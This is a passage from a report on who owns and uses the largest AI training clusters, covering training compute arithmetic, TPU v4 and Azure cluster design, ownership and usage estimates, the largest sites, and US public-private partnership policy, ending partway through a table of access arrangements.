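# Who holds the largest AI training clusters, and what governments can see of them and use

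## What a training cluster is: OpenAI's Azure machine and Google's TPU v4 pods

An AI training cluster, also called an AI supercomputer, is a large number of AI chips on one site, networked so that they can train a single model together. Two well-known early examples are the machine that Microsoft built in 2020 for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google's TPU v4 pods, which went into service the same year. Later clusters are far larger. Companies own most of this capacity, but governments want some oversight of the most capable models, and they want computing power for their own researchers. The four competing policies are to work with the owners by agreement, to require them to report on their machines and customers, to build government clusters, and to direct the private ones. The case for each policy depends on assumptions about how many chips a model needs and who controls them,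 so this report describes the engineering first.

### Why one model takes thousands of chips

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training. During a training run, the chips read text in pieces called tokens, predict each next token, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeat this with more text. Almost all the arithmetic is multiplying large matrices. AI chips are processors that specialise in it: GPUs, which Nvidia first sold for computer graphics, and TPUs, which Google designs. The general-purpose processors (CPUs) in the same servers mostly supply the chips with data and coordinate them. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, uses the same kinds of chip but seldom needs thousands of them working in sync.

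"Compute" means both computing capacity and the amount of computation done with it. The unit of amount is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the unit of speed is the FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a training run takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The model's prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15×10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14×10²³ listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). OpenAI has not published a figure for its successor, GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is 2×10²⁵ FLOP, about 64 times as much.

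Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a theoretical peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) in a 16-bit number format common in training, according to *Mecellem Models* (2026). One H100 working at 40% of that peak would take about 1,600 years to train GPT-4. The model also wouldn't fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. For comparison, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten H100s can hold. Training also has to store a good deal of other data.

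Engineers therefore divide the job among the chips. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways of doing this into three kinds. In data parallelism, each chip works on different examples and sends the others its gradients, the corrections it has calculated for the parameters. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single large matrix operation. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the chips holding adjacent layers. Large runs combine all three.

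Each of these divisions creates traffic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a main set-up in which 16,384 H100s processed 16 million tokens for each parameter update. At the reported speed of 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, one update took about six seconds, and the chips had to combine their gradients each time. Chips that shared a matrix operation exchanged results far more often. Meta normally kept tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, within a server of eight GPUs, and let data parallelism, which tolerates delay best, span the building. GPUs had full bandwidth within groups of 3,072, but the links between groups could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the chips could in principle send.

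A cluster's network can limit training more than its chips do. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a Swiss public supercomputer. Once the run was stable, its main bottleneck was the network and software that joined the chips into one job, rather than the chips' peak speed. The paper calls this the "communication wall". Part of the problem was that small control messages were sent in the wrong class of network traffic and were delayed behind other data.

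Engineering constraints still keep training at a single site, and some researchers are trying to overcome them. *Agora* (2026) presents a method for training over the ordinary internet in which machines send data while they compute, so that they don't have to wait for the network. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the arithmetic on each machine, so a wider model needs less bandwidth per unit of computation. The paper draws on only two configurations and does not claim a scaling law.

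### OpenAI's machine in Azure

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". It had more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server. Such a connection could transfer a copy of GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each, in seven seconds, compared with almost eight hours for a home line of 100 megabits per second. The machine was hosted in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing over the internet. Other Azure customers could rent the same types of chip and network.

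Microsoft also said that the system would rank among the five fastest on the TOP500, a public list of supercomputers ranked by speed on a standard benchmark, but it had not submitted a result. When The Register published *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer*, a spokesperson could not give the benchmark speed or the types of chip, and OpenAI had nothing to add. The Register guessed that the system would place fourth or fifth, and later learned from industry sources that the GPUs were Nvidia V100s. That agrees with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which mentions V100s "on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". Microsoft's claim about the ranking is plausible but unconfirmed. A submitted score would have settled the rank but revealed little about training performance, because the benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic and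 training mostly uses shorter, faster number formats.

### Google's TPU v4 pod

Google calls a unit of interconnected TPUs a "pod", and a TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips. The chips sit in 64 blocks, each a 4×4×4 cube that fills one rack together with its 16 CPU hosts. Electrical cables connect neighbouring chips within a block. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, 96 in all, which run to optical switches. Links from opposite faces go to the same switch, so the end of a row of chips can connect back to its beginning, a layout called a torus. Pairing the links this way gives 48 switches, each connected to all 64 blocks.

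Each switch contains tiny mirrors that reflect light from one fibre into another without reading the data it carries. The mirrors can change position in milliseconds, so Google can rewire the pod by software without moving any cables. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the switches and other optical equipment make up less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

Google chose this design mainly to cope with failures. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) explains that all the chips in a job must be up at the same moment to synchronise the parameters, so one failed process interrupts the whole run. A pod has 1,024 CPU hosts. If each were available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be up together only about 36% of the time. On an average day 0.08% of the machines fail, which is close to one per pod. In the previous generation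 the wiring was fixed, so a job that needed 256 chips had to wait for 256 healthy, idle chips next to one another. A TPU v4 job of that size can use any four healthy blocks in the pod, and the switches join them. When a block fails, the job restarts from its last saved copy on other blocks. The paper, written by Google employees, reports 99.98% availability for the system as a whole.

The same switches let users choose a shape for each job. A job on 512 chips can run on an 8×8×8 cube or on a long 4×4×32 block, which may suit pipeline parallelism better. In one example from Jouppi and colleagues, changing both the shape and the way the model was divided made a language-model job 2.3 times as fast as a novice's first set-up. Similar changes sped up an expert's set-up for GPT-3 by a factor of 1.2.

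Few jobs use a whole pod. In a sample from one day in November 2022, 29% of the jobs' allotments had fewer than 64 chips and only 8% had 2,048 or more. A cluster that can train one very large model may spend most days running many smaller jobs.

### How long a training run takes

The time a run needs follows from the size of the job and the speed of the machine:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

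Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the job achieves. It falls short of 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. A TPU v4 chip has a peak of 275 teraFLOP/s, so a full pod peaks at 1.13×10¹⁸ FLOP/s and delivers about 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At that rate, the estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 would take 44 million seconds, or 514 days. With 200,000 H100s, a number within the range of the large company clusters that followed, it would take about three days.

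| Machine, at 40% utilisation | H100-equivalents | GPT-3 (3.14×10²³ FLOP) | GPT-4 estimate (2×10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TPU v4 pod (4,096 chips) | about 1,140 | 8 days | 514 days |
| 16,384 H100s, as for Llama 3 | 16,384 | 13 hours | 36 days |
| 200,000 H100s | 200,000 | 1 hour | 3 days |

H100-equivalents express the size of a mixed set of chips as the number of H100s with the same performance, measured here by peak speed. The conversion is rough. For example, Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed 13% higher than the TPU v4's, but Google reports that the TPU v4 was 1.15 to 1.67 times as fast on two standard benchmarks with the same number of chips.

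Forty per cent is a reasonable figure for a well-tuned run, but actual results vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming above it. Llama 3 achieved 38% to 43%. ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, as cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A run at 20% would take twice as long as the table shows.

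What counts as useful work also varies. Some runs repeat part of the calculation to save memory, and the usual measure of utilisation excludes the repeats. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces a version of the formula from the training software Megatron-LM that uses eight FLOP per parameter per token, rather than the rule of thumb of six, because it includes a second forward pass.

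The three-day figure is the least certain, because the formula treats utilisation as constant, and utilisation tends to fall as a job spreads over more chips. Llama 3's utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the chips from 8,192 to 16,384 but kept the number of tokens per update the same, which gave each group of chips less to do between exchanges. An update of 16 million tokens spread over 200,000 chips would leave 80 tokens per chip. Larger updates would help, up to a point. On the Swiss machine, Coles and colleagues measured about 80% of perfect scaling at 4,096 GPUs, after months of repairs to the software. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a larger loss at a much smaller size, in a run whose throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second as it grew from 16 servers to 60, until the engineers changed how they had split the model.

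Congestion and breakdowns also slow training. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that network faults slow down 40% to 50% of large training jobs, by 15% to 35% on average. Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, failures in the GPUs' memory 72, and switches or cables 35. Automatic recovery still kept the chips training more than 90% of the time. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 200,000 H100s would have one every fifteen minutes, and a ten-minute recovery routine would take up most of the run. Three days is best read as a lower bound for an ordinary run on such a machine.

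### Owning, hosting, renting, training

Phrases like "OpenAI's supercomputer" or "Google's pods" don't distinguish between four roles. An owner holds the chips. A host supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A compute provider may rent the chips to customers, usually as a cloud service. A developer trains a model on them.

Google fills all four roles with the TPU v4. It owns the pods, houses them in its own data centres, rents some of them out through Google Cloud and trains its own models on others. In 2020 OpenAI only rented and trained; Microsoft owned and hosted the Azure machine. "Rented" is slightly loose, since The Register described the machine as part of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, but OpenAI was in the position of a customer with a reserved machine. A national centre ran the Swiss supercomputer, and researchers from two universities designed the model and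 its training. The roles matter for policy because the parties know different things. An owner can count its chips, a host can measure the electricity they use, and whoever does the training chooses the model and data.

"Private" refers only to the first role. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) classes a machine as private if a company owns it and as public if a government body or a university does. A third class covers machines with owners from both sectors, as well as private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. In information technology, "private cloud" instead means cloud infrastructure reserved for one organisation, whoever owns it. OpenAI's machine was private because Microsoft owned it, and it would still have been private if Azure had rented it to government laboratories.

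## Why the largest clusters belong to companies

Most of the large clusters built since OpenAI's Azure machine also belong to companies. In 2019, governments and universities still owned more of the known capacity for AI work than companies did, and the fastest known machine was Summit, which belonged to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy. By March 2025, companies owned about four-fifths of the known capacity, and the fastest known machine was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee.

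### How ownership changed

No government or trade body publishes a full register of training clusters, so Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues compiled a list for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They ran automated web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day steps. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, and the team checked the candidates by hand. They added machines from the TOP500 list and from records of well-known AI models. A machine qualified if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine when it went into service, and about 500 systems from the period did.

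Companies owned just under 40% of the listed performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership make up the rest. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance grows about eightfold in six years.

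| Date | Leading machine | Owner | 16-bit FLOP/s | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.46×10¹⁸ | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 1.44×10¹⁹ | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 2.43×10¹⁹ | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 1.98×10²⁰ | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

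The team estimates that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and coverage varies by company. The list includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's. It includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Because coverage is so low, adding one large machine could noticeably change the shares.

The gaps in the list probably make companies' share look smaller than it is, because governments usually announce their machines and companies often don't. If the list had captured public capacity four times as completely as private capacity, the true public share in 2025 would have been under 5%. Counting classified government machines would raise the public share, but they would have to be very large to reverse a shift of this size. So the direction of the change is much more certain than the exact percentages.

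### Who owns the chips

More recently, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets. Epoch's ownership estimates start from chips sold, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* starts from machines found. The two sources aren't independent, because three of the paper's four authors had Epoch affiliations.

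The 71% covers only five companies, so it does not replace the earlier 80%. The other 29% includes xAI, smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms as well as public bodies. The world's governments and universities together therefore owned at most 29%, and probably far less.

Most of these chips come from Nvidia, which doesn't publish a list of its customers and their purchases. It does tell investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies, usually about half. To divide that revenue among the buyers, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.

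Epoch checks analysts' estimates against capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Listed companies report this figure. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11%. If that share had stayed constant in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex would have fallen while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI spending. Epoch considered this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. For chips that a company designs for itself, Epoch treats the designer as the owner.

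The method identifies the big owners well but leaves uncertainty about each one. Few analysts cover Oracle's purchases. The estimates omit chips smuggled into China and count chips when the seller records the revenue, which can be months before the chips are in use. Epoch AI also warns that some machines it assigns to one company have several legal owners, such as a data-centre developer or outside investors.

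### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little hardware, so ownership figures alone understate their importance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
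|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from the power they use. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so 1.9 gigawatts could supply 1.3 million of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, uses about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s,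 so a fleet of only GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation, and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million, which is close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

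The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The estimate of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is separating the AI laboratory's capacity from that of the rest of the company, which also uses AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos.

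Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the researcher who made these estimates, puts the world's working capacity at that time at about 16 million if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six. The five would have used 38% of the larger total or about half of the smaller. Much of the world's AI capacity is therefore used for something other than developing or running the most advanced models, although that may change if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry.

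### How OpenAI came to rent

OpenAI has depended on rented machines since 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it and became its exclusive cloud provider. The Azure machine followed in 2020, and Microsoft later sold access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity ended in stages. In January 2025 it became a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft declined. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

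The large site in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the change. An older entry in Epoch AI's list of clusters records a plan for Oracle to lease the machine to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Epoch AI's newer list of data centres lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user, with no role for Microsoft. OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips, and by February 2026 it had signed contracts with Google and Amazon.

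Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips in Azure and sells access to its customers. It used to pass 20% of the revenue to OpenAI, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received no share since another renegotiation in April 2026. The computing capacity Microsoft uses for this may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own rented fleet, and OpenAI probably can't redirect it to research. Finding out how much computing power serves OpenAI's models would therefore require asking both companies.

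Anthropic began renting from several owners earlier. At the end of 2025, its largest block of chips was at an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. It rented other chips from Amazon and Google, and began renting from CoreWeave in April 2026. Epoch AI reports that soon afterwards Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's original Colossus machine (Colossus 1) and part of its successor. xAI competes with Anthropic in selling AI models and by then belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

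Google owns most of the chips it trains on. It held about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. About half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which runs Google's own models for business customers and rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, probably uses somewhat less than half. Google can move chips between these uses without negotiating with another owner, although its contracts with cloud customers limit this. Google also rents some capacity from others, and Epoch AI lists it among SpaceX's customers.

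### The largest sites in late 2026

Companies have held the record for the largest AI site throughout Epoch AI's series, which begins in August 2024 with a Google site of 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 the next month and 200,000 in February 2025. The record then moved among Amazon's New Carlisle campus, a Microsoft site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, which reached about 760,000 in May 2026. On average, the record doubled every seven months. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues had projected about 500,000 for June 2026 by extrapolating a slower trend.

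Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the following ranking for November 2026. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Listed users | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW |
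| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Larger sites are under construction, including one in Wisconsin that Microsoft plans to expand to about 2,260 MW by 2028.

Colossus 2 is the largest cluster by computing capacity, with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That estimate is based on Epoch's figure for a Chinese site, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. New Carlisle has more power but relies on Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the latest Nvidia chips.

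The researchers work from satellite photographs, building permits and company statements. If they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise they often estimate the power from the cooling equipment visible at the site. About 80% of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the roughly 10% difference between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 is too small to show which site has more power.

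A site can also be larger than any training cluster on it. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within ten kilometres, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins their chips. A ranking of sites therefore shows where the chips are, but not how many could train one model together.

### Why companies moved ahead

Companies seem to have overtaken governments in 2024 for one reason and pulled further ahead for another. Meta's GenAI 2024a overtook the US government's Frontier with fewer chips and roughly the same power. Its hardware cost about $300 million more, which the US government could have afforded. One year later, the leading private machine cost $7 billion, more than ten times what any government had spent on a comparable project.

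Governments had built their leading machines for other work, such as scientific simulation. Summit served many branches of science, and simulations of physical systems often need the 64-bit arithmetic that AI training mostly avoids. For example, Fugaku, a Japanese public supercomputer without GPUs, comes close to Microsoft's Eagle on the TOP500 benchmark, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

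This explanation works for Fugaku but less well for the newest American machines. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 22% of Colossus's performance in 16-bit arithmetic and cost about $600 million, roughly a twelfth of Colossus's estimated cost. The comparison is loose because that estimate could be off by a factor of three and national laboratories get unusually large discounts. Still, a government can get substantial AI performance from a machine it buys for science. Governments fell behind mainly because they bought few such machines and did not increase their budgets nearly as fast as companies did.

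Pilz and colleagues attribute the companies' pace to a cycle in which better machines produced better models, which attracted customers and investors, whose money paid for still better machines. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, according to figures from the financial publisher The Motley Fool, cited by Quartz (2026). As of May 2026, their spending for the year was projected to reach $600–700 billion. These totals include warehouses and ordinary data centres as well as AI clusters, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

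AI revenue has not covered the spending, however. Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of the five hyperscalers would exceed the cash from their operations within months, and much of that cash comes from older businesses such as advertising and online retail. Expected revenue therefore explains the spending better than current revenue does. Companies could build early because shareholders and lenders accepted the risk, and some of the expected revenue has since arrived. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A research ministry has no comparable way to finance a machine against possible future sales.

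A company with a popular model also needs chips to run it for users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it split its computing power about evenly between inference and R&D. This need explains why companies own so many machines, while governments usually build a few for researchers. It is a weaker explanation for the size of the largest machines, because inference can run on many smaller ones. Still, a company can spread the cost of a large site over several uses. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs, which left room for experiments and customers.

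Epoch AI's breakdown by manufacturer shows that Google became the largest owner of AI capacity through its TPUs. Designing its own chips gives Google a supply that doesn't depend on Nvidia's allocation, and Amazon has followed with Trainium. But Microsoft and Meta, two of the four largest owners, rely mostly on bought chips, and xAI built Colossus from Nvidia's. In-house design therefore helps explain how the companies rank, but not why they passed governments, which could also buy from Nvidia. National laboratories even paid less. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Summit's GPUs were sold at nearly half price and that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip.

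The performance of the leading machine grew by an average of 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025, so a machine designed to match the leader would have only 16% of the leader's performance if it opened two years late. Companies have moved quickly. xAI doubled Colossus from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in less than six months, and developers have turned empty land into working AI sites in under two years. Slow public procurement probably contributed to the gap between government and company machines, but its effect is hard to separate from that of smaller budgets. Even if bought faster, a $600 million machine would still have been far behind one that cost $7 billion.

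**Electricity.** Power seems unlikely to have caused the original shift, since Frontier and Meta's machine in the table of leading machines both needed about 40 MW. It has since become a serious constraint, and Pilz and colleagues expect it to limit growth more than chips or money. Companies face this constraint too, because governments and regulated utilities control the grid connections and permits they need. A government willing to pay for the chips might have an advantage in getting power for a gigawatt site.

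### Where the machines are

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues found, and China had about 15%. In H100-equivalents, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. The American lead over China is nearly eightfold by that count but only about fivefold in 16-bit arithmetic, because the H100-equivalents here take 8-bit speed into account, which many older and Chinese chips lack.

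The Chinese figures are the least reliable. China's share appeared to rise to about 40% in early 2022 and then fall, but this may be a result of gaps in the list, which contains only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chinese owners also stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions.

American companies were well placed when AI became a commercial business, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019. The US government has since restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the effect of weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists it at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, which is 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing capacity. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger and had reached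 about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January.

Newer estimates don't give a reliable split by country. The five hyperscalers with 71% of the world's capacity are all American, but they also build abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't show where the chips are. Epoch's separate map of data centres covered about 44% of world capacity in September 2026. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, and so is every site that has held the size record since 2024.

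Some large projects are elsewhere. OpenAI plans to use a site in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42, and Epoch AI projects that the site will reach two million H100-equivalents by 2028. DayOne's data centre at Nusajaya, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, more than twice as many as Alibaba's site. Epoch does not list who owns or uses those chips.

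## The case for private clusters and voluntary partnership

Since 2025 the US government has mostly accepted that companies own the largest clusters, and it has tried to get computing power from them by agreement. Supporters of this approach argue that private capital builds clusters faster than public budgets can, that AI chips become outdated too quickly for government purchasing, that a separate state fleet would compete with companies for the same chips and electricity, and that firms share more when they cooperate willingly than when they are under orders. The policy still allows supercomputers on government sites, and the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, wants new ones built there with companies paying much of the cost.

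### The administration's argument

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. The plan gives the government a supporting role, such as speeding up permits, and tells agencies to partner with technology companies so that researchers can use private computing, models and data. According to Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, including one to speed up federal permits for data centres.

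Another order, in November 2025, created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order gave the energy secretary 90 days to list the computing available to the programme, including what industry partners could offer, and required him to write standard partnership agreements.

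Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. He calls the gap between the computing that laboratories and universities could use and what they have "massive", and wants to close it with "novel partnership models" (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). He says the aim is to "mobilize the entire capacity of capital, innovation, and scientific and engineering expertise" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

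Companies have welcomed the policy. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a statement from Amazon looking forward to "continued collaboration". Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, called its deal with the Energy Department "public-private collaboration at its best". These companies stand to gain sales, lighter regulation and faster permits, so their praise is weak evidence that the policy serves the public.

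### Money and speed

Private money is available on a scale that the laboratories' budgets have not matched. In July 2026 Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, asked companies how they might help build and use a centre with 100,000 GPUs. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). That is about ten times the cost of El Capitan, the government machine in California, but about 1.5% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital projects in 2025. Congress could provide this money, but the Genesis order cannot, because an executive order provides no new funding, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

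The best comparison of speed is between two supercomputers the Energy Department announced on the same day in October 2025, both for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) promised Lux, which AMD would help finance, for early 2026. Discovery, which the department is buying by its traditional method, would arrive in 2028. The department says co-investment can cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months".

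The comparison favors the partnership model because Lux uses chips that AMD was already making, while Discovery depends on AMD's next generation. A conventional purchase of existing chips might also have been quick. Lux also took longer than planned. It opened to scientists in November 2026 (TechRadar, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026), almost 13 months after the announcement. That is still well ahead of Discovery, which should be ready for use in 2029, according to IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*, a repost of a Reuters report.

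Delays matter because a cluster designed to match the leading machine can be far behind by the time it opens. But a company's machine in a government laboratory ages too, unless the contract requires the company to replace the chips. A cloud customer can move to newer chips when its contract ends, and the provider has to find another use for the old ones. Chip ageing is therefore a better argument for renting than for co-financing a machine.

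### Chips, electricity and cooperation

A state cluster would compete with companies for chips, grid connections and electricians. The Action Plan says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. How much the cluster would affect companies depends on its size. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips would equal about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It would draw about 210 MW, enough to matter to a local grid but much less than the largest company sites. A partnership machine of the same size would need just as many chips and as much power. The government could avoid competing for new hardware only by sharing machines that companies already run.

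The claim about willingness is plausible for expertise, because a government can order a company to hand over chip-hours, but it is harder to order useful advice from the company's engineers. That advice can be valuable. On the Swiss public supercomputer, training ran well only after months of software repairs. The Genesis Mission tries to attract such help with favourable terms. Teams of laboratories, universities and companies typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The order establishing the mission also calls for clear policies on trade secrets. Within a month of the order, 24 companies had signed initial agreements.

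Their interest shows that companies will join on attractive terms, but not that they share more than they would under orders, since there is no group of compelled companies to compare them with. The claim that voluntary partners share more is also much weaker for information that a company wants to keep from competitors, such as the size of its next training run, because a voluntary partner can leave that out.

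### Seven ways to use a private cluster by agreement

Different forms of government access to company technology give the government different amounts of control. The last column of the table concerns training a frontier model, which is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

| Arrangement | Owner of the hardware | Who sets priorities | Who can see the government's data | Frontier-scale training run? |
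|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying cloud time | Provider | Agency, for the time it buys | Agency; provider's access depends on contract and encryption | Yes, if the provider has enough networked chips free |
| Compute credits | Provider | Public programme or provider chooses projects | Researchers; provider's access as for cloud time | No, the grants are too small |
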